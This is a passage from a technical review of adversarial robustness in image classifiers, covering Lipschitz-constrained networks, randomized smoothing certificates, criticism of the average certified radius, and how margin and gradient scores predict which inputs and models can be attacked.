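- A penalty on the difference between WᵀW and the identity matrix pushes W towards being orthogonal, so that it preserves lengths. The limit is only approximate, because training doesn't reduce the penalty exactly to zero.
- A formula converts freely chosen parameters into a valid matrix. For example, subtracting the transpose of any square matrix from it and taking the matrix exponential always gives an orthogonal matrix.
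- A modified training algorithm moves W only along the set of orthogonal matrices, so the limit holds after every step. LipNeXt, published in 2026, uses this approach in networks with a billion parameters.

The activation function matters too. A ReLU discards negative values, which shrinks many changes and makes the network less sensitive than its limit allows. GroupSort instead sorts the values in small groups, which preserves the length of small changes. Adding each layer's input back to its output also helps. 1-Lipschitz networks with these connections can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, even if they use ReLUs. Standard attention layers have no finite global Lipschitz constant, which is a problem for the language models covered later.

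A known Lipschitz bound L is not enough, because a 1-Lipschitz network with tiny margins has tiny certified radii. Developers therefore train for large margins, for example with a loss that stays positive until the margin exceeds √2 · L · ε. The resulting margins can still be smaller than those of ordinary networks that are less robust. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but an ℓ2 change of about 0.07 is enough to change its answer. The 1-Lipschitz network has a margin of only 0.34, which gives a certified radius of about 0.24.

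The limit need not be 1. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) trained networks with different values of L and also tried adjusting L during training. After each pass through the data, their method lowers L if the network is overconfident on held-out images and raises L if it is underconfident. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results in ℓ2. The certified figures are for perturbations of size 36/255 (about 0.14) and the attacked figures are for AutoAttack at 0.5, so the two columns are not directly comparable.

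| Network | Unaltered images | Certified at 0.14 | Attacked at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 47.5% |
| L = 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 51.8% |
| L = 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 46.1% |
| L = 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 41.9% |
| L = 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 32.8% |
| Adjusted L, trained for larger margins | 76.9% | 63.1% | 53.0% |
| Adversarial training, no limit | 87.0% | – | 61.9% |

The six networks with a Lipschitz limit rank in the same order in both columns (Kendall's τ = 1). They share an architecture, a training approach and a method of proof, so looseness in the bounds distorts their ranking much less than in Han and Kim's mixed group, though it still distorts the gaps between their scores. At L = 128, the network withstands AutoAttack at 0.5 on 32.8% of images, so it should withstand attacks at 0.14 on at least as many, but the certificate covers only 0.8%.

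The network trained adversarially without a limit has the highest accuracy under AutoAttack, almost nine percentage points above the best network with a limit, and it is also more accurate on unaltered images. It has no entry in the certified column because the certification method needs a proven L, so a leaderboard of certified accuracy would leave it out.

Certified accuracy is much lower on harder datasets. With an adjusted L and no extra encouragement of large margins, Chiron and colleagues certified 10.4% of images on CIFAR-100 and 12.9% on Tiny-ImageNet at the same perturbation size of 36/255. Accuracy on unaltered images was 57.3% and 42.8%, respectively. More training data improves certified accuracy. Brau and colleagues cite gains of up to eight percentage points from adding artificially generated images, and a CIFAR-10 result in which each doubling of the training set raised certified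 accuracy by about 5%.

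## Certified radii from random noise

The methods in the previous section prove a radius by analysing the network's weights, which becomes slow or gives loose bounds as networks grow. Randomized smoothing uses only the network's predictions, so it works on models of any size or design. It builds a new classifier that adds random noise to many copies of an input x and returns the class the network predicts most often. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves the formula that turns the counts of these predictions into a radius.

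### From votes to a radius

The noise is Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, drawn independently for every component of the input. Let p be the probability that the network gives the winning class to a noisy copy. Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Run the network on 100 noisy copies and note the most common class.
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for that class.
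3. Turn the count into a lower confidence limit on p, which has at most a 0.1% chance of exceeding the true p.
4. If the limit is above ½, return the class and a certified radius of σΦ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise, abstain.

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Since Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, the certified radius shrinks to zero as the winning class's probability falls to 0.5. The second step needs fresh noisy copies because the class may have won the first count partly by luck. Unlike the proofs in the previous section, this certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

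In the running example at x = 0.2 with σ = 1, a noisy copy gets the positive answer when the noise is above −1.2, which has probability p = Φ(1.2) ≈ 0.885. The ideal radius is therefore 1.2, equal to the robust radius. Sampling gives a smaller radius because it uses a lower limit on p. About 88,500 positive votes out of 100,000 give a limit of 0.882 and a radius of 1.18, while 88 out of 100 give a limit of only 0.75 and a radius of 0.67.

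### Why the theorem holds

The noisy copies form a cloud centred on x, and changing the input by δ moves the whole cloud by δ. We know only that the network assigns the winning class to a share p of the original cloud, so we need to find how small that share could become after the move.

The worst possible network gives the winning class to the points that the move makes rarest. For Gaussian noise, how much rarer or commoner a point becomes depends only on its position along the direction of δ. The worst region is therefore everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. After the move, the share of the cloud in that region is

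Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

This stays above ½ as long as ‖δ‖₂ is below σΦ⁻¹(p), which is the certified radius. No method can prove a larger radius from p alone, because a network with this flat boundary would change its prediction just beyond that radius.

The result also divides a margin by a steepness. As a function of the input, Φ⁻¹(p) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, so smoothing provides a known Lipschitz bound for any network without restricting its layers.

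The radius is exact in the running example because the positive class occupies everything to the right of −1, and in one dimension a region with a single boundary point is the worst case. Cohen and colleagues proved that the radius is also exact for any two-class linear classifier in any number of dimensions. Their counterexample shows that the certified radius can be too small even in one dimension. Suppose a network outputs "negative" between −0.61 and 0.61 and "positive" everywhere else. At x = 0 with σ = 1, about 54% of the noisy copies land outside the interval, so the vote is positive and the certified radius is about 0.1. Moving away from 0 in either direction only increases the positive share, so the smoothed classifier outputs "positive" everywhere and its true robust radius is infinite.

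### The radius belongs to the vote

In that counterexample, the network itself outputs "negative" at 0, so anyone who applied the certificate to the network would get even its output at 0 wrong. The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, so a system that relies on it must also take the vote for every prediction.

Sutton and colleagues found that random noise rarely exposes adversarial examples, so a high p is weak evidence that the underlying network is hard to attack. Smoothing leaves those examples in place but makes them matter less, because a small change to the input moves the wide cloud of noisy inputs only slightly. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical length of about 14, while the certified radii at that noise level are all below 1.

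In 2019, certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. Predicting its class from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images because no class had a large enough lead. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier to test how tight the certificates were. The attack succeeded on 17% of the certified images within 1.5 times the certified radius and on 53% within twice the radius, so for about half of the images the certified radius was more than half the robust radius. For the others, either the certificate was looser or the attack missed an adversarial example within twice the radius. These certificates are still far closer to the attack distances than most of the Lipschitz bounds in the previous section.

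### How sample count and noise level shape the score

If every noisy copy gets the same answer, p could be exactly 1, but no finite sample can prove it. With n unanimous votes and an error allowance of α, the confidence limit is α^(1/n). This puts a ceiling on the radius of every input, however robust. With α = 0.001, the ceilings are:

| Samples | Highest possible radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
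| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |

A million samples would raise the maximum certified radius only to about 4.3σ. Inputs with unanimous votes all receive the same radius, so the score can't rank them.

Below the ceiling, the radius grows much faster as p approaches 1. With 100,000 samples, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 lifts the radius from 2.3σ to 3.0σ. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) notes that raising p from 0 to 0.76 produces the same gain. For a single model with fixed settings, the radius still ranks inputs in the same order as their vote counts, but the uneven growth matters when someone averages the radii.

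The radius scales with the noise level σ, but more noise makes images harder to recognise. Developers usually train the network on noisy images to help it recognise them. The table gives Sun and colleagues' results for such a network on CIFAR-10, with 100,000 samples. The last five columns show certified accuracy at each ℓ2 radius.

| σ | Ceiling | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
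| 0.25 | 0.95 | 81.3% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 3.8 | 51.5% | 36.5% | 23.8% | 13.1% | 6.0% |

The zeros result from the upper limit on the certified radius. At σ = 0.25, that limit is below 1, so the 0% at radius 1 doesn't measure how easily an attack of size 1 would succeed.

Gaussian noise gives an ℓ2 radius, and dividing it by the square root of the number of input components gives an ℓ∞ radius. For a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an unchanged prediction only for ℓ∞ changes of up to about 2.3/255, well short of the usual 8/255.

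### The bias against narrow decision regions

Noise doesn't affect all classes equally. If a class occupies a narrow region of the input space, most noisy copies of its members land outside it, and the vote goes to a neighbouring class. In the counterexample above, the network's "negative" interval extends 0.61 on either side of 0. At σ = 0.8 the smoothed classifier's interval extends about 0.41, and above σ ≈ 0.91 it disappears.

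The effect is much stronger in high dimensions. Suppose a class fills a ball of radius 13 centred on an image in the space of CIFAR-10 images. Noise with σ = 0.25 nearly always has a length close to 13.9, so almost every noisy copy falls outside the ball. The class therefore loses the vote, even though the network's boundary is 13 units from the image.

Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, proved that bounded decision regions shrink and eventually vanish as the noise level σ grows, and that some unbounded ones also shrink. They also trained CIFAR-10 networks at several values of σ and smoothed each network with the σ used to train it. They averaged the certified radius in two ways, counting misclassified images as zero or leaving them out.

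| σ | Accuracy on the worst class | Accuracy on the best class | Mean radius, errors as zero | Mean radius, correct images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| 3.0 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 0.32 | 1.80 |

By the last column, the model at σ = 3 is by far the most robust, but it almost never recognises one of the ten classes. At σ = 1, the weak class was cats. Training without noise gave worse results, with zero accuracy on at least eight of the ten classes at σ = 0.25. Training on noisy images helps, but Mohapatra and colleagues proved that it doesn't always eliminate the shrinkage, because it optimises the network's answers on single noisy copies rather than the outcome of the vote.

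### The case against the average certified radius

Since 2020, many papers have summarised a smoothed model in one number, the average certified radius, which is the mean over the test set, counting zero for every image that the model misclassifies or abstains on. Sun and colleagues reviewed 13 papers from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten customised the model and claimed the best results so far. Seven of those ten based the claim on the average radius alone, without higher certified accuracy at every radius.

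Sun and colleagues proved that a useless classifier can have an arbitrarily high average certified radius. A classifier that always answers with the most common of K classes is right on at least 1/K of the inputs. Noise never changes its answer, so each of those inputs gets the largest radius that the number of noise samples allows. That maximum grows without limit as the number of samples rises, and so does the average.

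This is unlikely to be a problem in practice. On ten balanced classes with σ = 1 and 100,000 samples, the constant classifier scores 0.38, below the 0.534 that Sun and colleagues report for ordinary training with noise. To reach 0.844, the highest CIFAR-10 score in their comparison, it would need roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ samples per image. Raising σ is a much easier way to increase the score. At σ = 3, the constant classifier would score 1.14 with the same 100,000 samples, so average radii are comparable only between models that use the same noise level.

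Even at a fixed noise level, the sample count can change which model ranks higher. Sun and colleagues compare two classifiers on a task with two equally common classes, with σ = 1. One always predicts the same class, and the other has p = 0.9 for the correct class on every input.

| Samples | Constant classifier | p = 0.9 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

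The constant classifier's average is half the ceiling, which keeps rising with the number of samples. The other classifier's average cannot exceed Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. Their ranking switches twice, and beyond 200 samples the constant classifier stays ahead, even though it is wrong on half the inputs and the other classifier's vote is right on all of them when it uses enough samples.

Real training methods show the same bias toward easy inputs. With σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, ordinary training with noise gives an average radius of 0.562 and an accuracy of 68.7%. CAT-RS, the best earlier method, raises the average radius to 0.757 but lowers the accuracy to 62.3%. Sun and colleagues also measured how strongly each image affects the network's weights during training. Easy images (p above 0.5) have less than half the effect of hard ones under ordinary training, but more than four times the effect under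 CAT-RS.

To show how much this preference alone could raise the average radius, Sun and colleagues made three changes to ordinary training. Partway through, they discarded the training images with the lowest p. They drew the remaining images more often if their certified radius was larger. They also replaced random noise with nearby noise of the same length that fooled the network. Their method had the highest average radius on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels they tested. The lead was clear at σ = 1, where they had discarded 42% of the training images and the average radius was 0.844, against 0.815 for CAT-RS. At the two lower levels, the leads were 0.002 and 0.003, about the size of the variation between training runs.

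Discarding hard images alone reached only 0.665 at σ = 1, and the record needed all three changes. Discarding also didn't always hurt accuracy. At σ = 0.5, combining it with redrawing kept accuracy at 68.5% and improved certified accuracy at every radius above zero, compared with ordinary training. Accuracy fell to 59.3% only when the adversarially chosen noise was added. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a method can score highest on this metric while doing worse on hard inputs, but weaker evidence that ignoring hard training images causes the harm.

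### Reporting the whole distribution

Sun and colleagues propose publishing the distribution of p itself, estimated from many samples. For each value from 0.5 to 1, it gives the share of test inputs on which the correct class has at least that probability. Readers can then work out certified accuracy for other sample counts without running the model again. For example, certifying a radius of 0.5 at σ = 1 with 100 samples and a 1% error allowance requires p of about 0.81. If 31.6% of test inputs reach that value, the expected certified accuracy is 31.6%.

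One model is better than another on this measure only if its share is higher at every p, so many pairs of models can't be ranked. At σ = 0.5, Sun and colleagues' own model has the highest average radius but the lowest share of any model for p below 0.75, where ordinary training does well. This makes it harder to build a leaderboard, but ranking models by average radius leaves out these differences. For comparisons with fixed sampling settings, Sun and colleagues suggest a simpler approach, which is to report the best certified accuracy at each radius across all values of σ.

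Later papers use different measures. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still analyses the average certified radius, alongside the loss of certified accuracy from using fewer samples. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports certified accuracy at chosen radii, on the grounds that a model that defaults to the majority class can't then score well unless it is correct. This reasoning holds only if the test set is balanced. If 90% of the traffic is harmless, a model that labels all traffic harmless has a certified accuracy of 90% at every radius up to the ceiling. Separate figures for each class would show that it detects no attacks.

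### Attempts to enlarge the radius

The formula σΦ⁻¹(p) is the best possible if p is the only information, so any improvement has to use something else. One source is the runner-up's probability, q. Cohen and colleagues' general formula is

radius = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

The formula that uses both p and q can certify inputs on which no class has a majority. With p = 0.45 and q = 0.20, it gives a radius of 0.36σ, where the simpler formula would abstain. But the runner-up could be any class, so a valid certificate needs confidence limits that hold for all classes at once. On ImageNet, the standard correction splits the error allowance into 1,000 parts, which loosens every limit. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) uses a small first sample to group the rarely chosen classes together. This usually leaves three to five groups, and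 the certificate remains valid.

The same paper uses the steepness of the underlying network. If the network can't change abruptly, the worst-case flat boundary in the proof is impossible and the true radius is larger. A usable limit on the steepness is hard to get. For a ResNet-110 trained without noise, the product of the layer norms gave a limit of 23 billion, while a gradient search near the inputs found a steepness of only about 235. Delattre and colleagues use estimates from gradient searches, so their enlarged radii are approximations and not certificates, as they acknowledge. The estimates help explain why smoothed models resist attacks better than their certificates suggest.

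A certificate at a nearby point can also increase an input's certified radius. In *Double Bubble, Toil and Trouble* (2022), Cullen, Montague and colleagues looked for a neighbour whose certified ball encloses the ball around the original input. The distance from the input to the edge of the larger ball is then also a valid radius. They report larger radii for more than 80% of Tiny-ImageNet images, with an average improvement of 5%.

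With exact probabilities, though, a single enclosing ball can't enlarge the certified radius. The Lipschitz property of Φ⁻¹(p) means that moving the input by some distance can raise its radius by at most that distance. In the running example, the radius at 1.2 is 2.2, but subtracting the distance of 1 gives the original 1.2. Real gains require combining several balls or ruling out points that aren't valid images, which Cullen and colleagues also do. Any other gain comes from sampling error, and picking the largest of many estimates weakens the guarantee.

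### Attempts to avoid the sampling

Other researchers have tried to get similar radii from far fewer runs of the network. Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta (2024), in *Accelerated Smoothing*, trained a second network to predict the vote counts and reported certification nearly 600 times faster on CIFAR-10. The average radius fell by 5–10%, compared with more than 50% when they cut the sample to 100. But they computed the confidence limit as if the predicted counts were real votes, so it doesn't cover the second network's mistakes, and some radii may be too large. *RRISE* (2026) also predicts the probabilities with a trained network, then uses a statistical calibration step to make the radii conservative.

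*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation. It approximates the network near the input with a linear function, works out how noise passes through that function, and derives a distribution over the class probabilities. With uniform noise on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at an ℓ1 radius of 3 rises from 29.2% to 81.0%, and certification is nearly ten times faster. A certificate that ignores the error of the linear approximation could overstate the radius, as the gradient scores do.

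Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace the guarantee for each input with one that holds on average. They use a test that takes little compute, such as whether the network's confidence exceeds a threshold, and calibrate it on unlabelled examples to limit how often it accepts an answer that an attacker has changed. On ImageNet, they set this limit at 5% for ℓ2 changes of up to 0.14.

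| Method | Answers approved | Network runs per image |
|---|---|---|
| Full smoothing | 70.1% | 2,000 |
| Cheap test alone | 56.1% | 51 |
| Cheap test, then smoothing if it fails | 72.4% | 829 |

Fifty of the 51 runs are for the vote that decides the answer. The method saves runs, but the 5% limit holds only on average over future inputs that resemble the calibration examples. The false approvals could all fall in one class, or on the images an attacker cares about. Zargarbashi and colleagues say that the guarantee doesn't apply to any particular input, so an approval can't serve as a certified radius for ranking images.

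## How well the scores predict which inputs and models can be attacked

Ranking inputs by logit margin takes much less computation than ranking them by certified radius, because a classifier computes the margin with every prediction. Ngnawé and colleagues tested the logit margin on 32 networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, 19 for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100. For each network, they ranked the test images by margin and compared the ranking with the distances to the nearest decision boundary found by the FAB attack.

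### The logit margin within one model

The table shows five of the networks. Vulnerable inputs are those with an attack distance of at most 8/255.

| Training method | Kendall's τ | AUROC | False alarms at 95% caught | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA training | 0.28 | 0.67 | 82.6% | 41.4% |
| Boundary-dynamics training | 0.43 | 0.83 | 83.4% | 63.9% |
| Adversarial training with diffusion-model images | 0.74 | 0.97 | 17.6% | 67.3% |
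| Standard adversarial training | 0.75 | 0.95 | 23.2% | 36.9% |
| Helper-based adversarial training (CIFAR-100) | 0.85 | 0.98 | 12.4% | 28.9% |

The first two rows are exceptions, but for the other 30 networks, τ is between 0.68 and 0.85, AUROC is at least 0.93, and the false-alarm rate is between 12% and 33%. How well the margins rank images doesn't depend on how robust the network is. For example, the network in the last row gets most images wrong under attack, but its margins rank images better than those of any other network in the study.

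This is good evidence, partly because the margin doesn't use gradients. FAB does, so gradient masking would inflate its attack distances without changing the margins, and the two rankings would tend to agree less. But masking can make CLEVER and PGD wrong in the same direction.

The result also holds beyond these 32 networks. On ten CIFAR-10 networks trained for ℓ2 attacks, τ ranges from 0.66 to 0.80 and the false-alarm rate from 6% to 22%. On five ImageNet networks, with 1,000 images each, τ ranges from 0.63 to 0.78 and the false-alarm rate from 25% to 36%.

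Even in a linear model, the margin can be an inaccurate measure of distance to the decision boundary when the weight differences between classes are unequal in size. Ngnawé and colleagues tested how much this matters by replacing the margin with the exact distance to the boundary in the network's last layer. This changed τ by at most 0.04, so most of the remaining error comes from the earlier layers.

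### Why the ranking can fail

Ngnawé and colleagues call a model margin-consistent if ranking all inputs by logit margin gives the same order as ranking them by robust radius. In their theorem, this is the condition for perfectly detecting vulnerable inputs at every perturbation size.

For one direction of the proof, suppose margin and radius rank the inputs in the same order. For any size ε, let the cut-off be the margin of the input with the largest radius not exceeding ε. Every vulnerable input then has a margin at or below the cut-off, and every robust input has a margin above it. For the other direction, suppose input A has a smaller margin than B but a larger radius. When ε equals B's radius, B is vulnerable and A is robust, but any cut-off that flags B also flags A.

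The theorem covers only perfect agreement and doesn't predict how many errors to expect at a given τ. In the first two rows of the table, for example, boundary-dynamics training has a much higher τ and AUROC than MMA training but a slightly worse false-alarm rate. That rate depends on the vulnerable inputs with the largest margins, so a few badly misranked ones can raise it sharply.

A small Lipschitz constant L doesn't guarantee that the margin ranks inputs well. An input's margin is at most L times its radius, so a fragile input can't have a large margin, but a robust input can still have a small one. With L = 1, two inputs with radii of 0.5 and 2 could have margins of 0.4 and 0.1, which would rank them in the wrong order. The running example shows a milder failure, a tie. Its slope never exceeds 1, and the margin is 1 at both x = 0.2 and x = 5, although the radii are 1.2 and 6.

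For the ranking to be reliable, the margin must also grow with the radius. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that this happens when the layers before the last one preserve distances, up to a constant factor, in the directions that lead to the boundary. They found that an image's attack distance correlates with how far the attack moves its internal features, and that this movement correlates with the logit margin. These correlations fit the hypothesis but don't show that distance preservation causes the reliable ranking.

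Both exceptions involve training methods that explicitly try to push the decision boundary away from the training images. Directly enlarging the radii may weaken their link with the margins, but Ngnawé and colleagues didn't test this explanation. MMA training for ℓ2 attacks still gave a τ of 0.66, so the method doesn't always destroy the ranking.

They partly fixed this by training a small five-layer network to predict the attack distance from the classifier's internal features. They ran the attack on 5,000 training images and used 1,000 of them for validation. The learned score raised τ from 0.28 to 0.57 for MMA training and from 0.43 to 0.62 for boundary-dynamics training, so the features contain information about the distance that the logit margin loses. Even so, the learned score ranks images less accurately for these two networks than the logit margin does for the other 30.

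### A triage example

Suppose a system receives 1,000 inputs, of which 300 are vulnerable, and sends suspicious ones to a person or a slower verifier. The operator wants to catch 95% of the vulnerable inputs, or 285. The number of robust inputs also flagged is the false-alarm rate times 700.

| Network and score | Robust inputs flagged | All inputs flagged | Share of flagged inputs that are vulnerable |
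|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-model images, logit margin | 123 | 408 | 70% |
| MMA training, logit margin | 578 | 863 | 33% |
| MMA training, learned score | 358 | 643 | 44% |
| Boundary-dynamics training, logit margin | 584 | 869 | 33% |
| Boundary-dynamics training, learned score | 231 | 516 | 55% |

Random selection would have to flag 950 inputs to catch 285 vulnerable ones on average. Selecting by margin does only a little better on the MMA network, but it avoids more than half of the reviews on the first network. In both cases, the system misses 15 vulnerable inputs.

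The operator has to choose a separate logit-margin cut-off for each model, because networks have different logit scales. Across the CIFAR-10 networks, the margin needed to catch 95% of vulnerable images ranges from 1.2 to 11.0. Choosing a cut-off requires attacking a sample of inputs first, but a few hundred can be enough. Ngnawé and colleagues attacked 500 images per network, chose a cut-off from them, and used it to estimate accuracy under attack on all 10,000. With 300 or more attacked images, the average error was below two percentage points for all but two networks, for which the estimates were poor.

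These rates come from ordinary test images. The adversarial examples that FAB found would also trigger the alarm, because FAB stops near the boundary, where margins are close to zero. An attacker willing to make a larger change could instead aim for a wrong answer with a large margin. Ngnawé and colleagues leave such attacks to future work.

The benefit of triage also depends on the mix of inputs. If 990 of the 1,000 inputs are vulnerable, flagging all 1,000 causes ten false alarms, so even a perfect score could save only ten reviews. The score's quality is also hard to measure, because moving one of the ten robust inputs from the top of the ranking to the bottom changes the AUROC by 0.1. Undefended image classifiers usually have this imbalance at a perturbation size of 8/255, which is why Ngnawé and colleagues studied only networks trained for robustness. The inputs of an undefended network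 still have different radii, but a score could separate them only at a much smaller perturbation size.

### Gradient size across models

Ranking models is harder than ranking inputs, because the scale of the scores can differ between models. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, tested whether models with larger input gradients are easier to attack. They trained five kinds of classifier to tell handwritten 8s from 9s: a linear support vector machine (SVM), an SVM with a curved boundary, logistic regression, ridge regression and a small neural network. They trained one version of each with weak regularisation (a penalty that discourages complex solutions) and one with strong.

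For all five kinds, the weakly regularised version had larger gradients on average and made more errors under ℓ2 attacks of size 1. The differences in error were statistically significant over ten different data splits. The same was true of Android malware detectors, where the attack could add features to a malicious app but not remove any.

The pattern didn't hold across different kinds of classifier. Weakly regularised logistic regression had the largest gradients but wasn't the most vulnerable model. Demontis and colleagues therefore warn against comparing gradient sizes across learning algorithms. Even for linear classifiers, the gradient norm alone isn't enough to rank robustness, because the radius also depends on the score gap.

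The two versions of each kind differ only in regularisation, which both shrinks gradients and improves robustness. The study therefore supports using gradient size to compare regularisation strengths for one algorithm, but it doesn't show that gradient size would rank models that differ in training data or architecture.

### Attacks made on another model

An attacker without access to a model can train a substitute, attack that, and hope that the same altered inputs fool the target. How well this works depends on the direction of the gradients as well as their size. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss and θ the angle between it and the substitute's gradient. For a small ℓ2 change of size ε,

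increase in the target's loss ≈ ε · ‖g‖₂ · cos θ

A direct attack has cos θ = 1, which gives the dual-norm formula for the largest first-order increase in loss. Suppose target A has a gradient norm of 2 and target B has a norm of 1, so A is more exposed to a direct attack. But if cos θ is 0.2 for A and 0.6 for B, the transferred attack raises A's loss by 0.4ε and B's by 0.6ε.

Demontis and colleagues found that this cosine, which they call gradient alignment, correlates with how well attacks transfer. When alignment was higher, the changes computed on the substitute were more similar to those computed on the target, and the transferred attack came closer to the direct attack's success. Both correlations were statistically significant. An outside attacker can't compute the alignment because it requires the target's gradient, and a defender can compute it only for the substitutes they think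 to try.

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested several such laboratory findings on commercial image-recognition services from Google, Amazon (AWS), Baidu and Alibaba (Aliyun). They made 36,000 altered images for each task, using 180 combinations of substitute model and attack. The finding about gradient size held on models they ran themselves, but they couldn't test it on the services, which don't reveal gradients. Demontis and colleagues had found that attacks made with simpler substitutes transfer better, but against the services, attacks made with a medium-depth substitute could transfer better than those made with shallower or deeper ones. The two papers define complexity differently, which may explain part of the disagreement.

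The services also changed places depending on what counted as success. The table shows average success rates for object recognition.

| Service | Correct answer lost | Same wrong answer as the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% |
| AWS | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% |

Kendall's τ between the two columns is 0, so no single vulnerability score could reproduce both orders. Baidu's service, for example, is the hardest to push towards a particular wrong answer but the second easiest to push away from the right one. These figures are now historical, and Mao and colleagues caution against using them to compare the companies, because they had to match each service's labels to their own by hand and set different confidence thresholds.

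### The GREAT Score

Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, propose ranking models without attacks or gradients. A generative model produces new images of known classes, and the classifier runs once on each. The score for an image is

1.25 × (confidence in the correct class − highest confidence in any other class)

or zero if the classifier is wrong. Confidences lie between 0 and 1, and the factor is √(π/2). The model's score is the average over 500 generated images. On an older graphics card, this took 0.007 to 0.038 seconds per image, against 3.6 to 61 seconds for AutoAttack. It also works on services that return only confidences, and Li and colleagues used it to compare six online gender classifiers. All six scored lower on faces with glasses than on faces without.

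Li and colleagues present the score as a certified lower bound on the average ℓ2 robust radius, but their proof has a gap. It relies on a fact related to randomized smoothing, that averaging a quantity between 0 and 1 over Gaussian noise limits how fast the average can change. Here the noise is the random code from which the generator makes an image, so the limit applies to changes in the code, but the proof applies it to changes in the image.

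Multiplying a classifier's logits by a large number pushes nearly every softmax confidence to 0 or 1 without moving the decision boundary. If the classifier is 95% accurate, its GREAT Score then approaches 1.25 × 0.95 ≈ 1.19. For comparison, Finlay and colleagues' undefended CIFAR-10 network had a median attack distance of only 0.09. Li and colleagues found that the score stayed below the CW attack's distance on 20 images, but that result came from a single robust network. It is safer to treat the GREAT Score as a measure of confidence that may correlate with robustness.

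They compared its ranking of 17 CIFAR-10 models with RobustBench's ranking at an ℓ2 perturbation size of 0.5. They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between two sets of ranks. Like Kendall's τ, it runs from −1 to 1, but it is usually further from zero on the same data.

| Comparison | Original score | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|
| With RobustBench | 0.66 | 0.90 |
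| With AutoAttack on the generated images | 0.37 | 0.69 |

The original score's errors can be large. Two networks withstand AutoAttack on similar shares of test images, 74.5% and 72.9%, but score 0.124 and 0.569 respectively. The scale of the confidences probably accounts for much of the error, since calibration only changes that scale.

To calibrate the score, Li and colleagues ran the CW attack on the generated images for every model, even though the score was meant to make such an attack unnecessary. They searched for the scaling that made the scores' ranking agree best with the CW distances. They tried four ways of turning logits into confidences, and the best agreement with RobustBench ranged from −0.50 to 0.90 depending on the choice. They fitted the scaling on all 17 models, so the 0.90 doesn't show how well the calibrated score would rank a new model.

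The attack results are an imperfect reference. AutoAttack's rankings on the generated images and on the real test images have a correlation of only 0.73, so no score could agree perfectly with both. On ImageNet, the GREAT Score's ranking has a correlation of 0.8 with RobustBench's, but the comparison includes only five models, and a random ranking would correlate at least that well about one time in 15.

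### The comparison of 1,344 networks

Most tests of model scores, including those of CLEVER and the Fisher information score, cover few networks. In *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) trained 1,344 CIFAR-10 networks, varying the architecture, training method, number of attack steps during training, optimiser, batch size, data augmentation, use of extra data and early stopping. They computed many measures on the training images and compared them with the networks' performance under a 10-step PGD attack at 8/255.

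The study's main question was which measures predict the robust generalisation gap, meaning how much less robust a network is on test images than on training images. Some networks withstood the attack on every training image, but none withstood it on more than 65% of test images. The input-gradient norm was one of the more consistent predictors of this gap, and networks with larger gradients tended to have smaller gaps (τ = −0.42). The norm also did well on more than 100 models from RobustBench.

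A network can have a small gap because it is equally fragile on all images, so this result is not evidence that gradient norms predict robustness. In an appendix, Kim and colleagues report how well the same measures predict accuracy under attack on the test images, which someone choosing a model would want to know. The last two columns of the table below give τ averaged over groups of networks that share a training method or a number of attack steps.

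| Measure on training images | All networks | Same training method | Same number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability margin after PGD | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Weight change tolerated, measured after PGD | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Change in class probabilities under PGD | −0.45 | −0.47 | −0.29 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate using PGD | −0.40 | −0.45 | −0.40 |
| Input-gradient norm after PGD | −0.38 | −0.41 | −0.29 |
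| Input-gradient norm | −0.17 | −0.13 | 0.04 |
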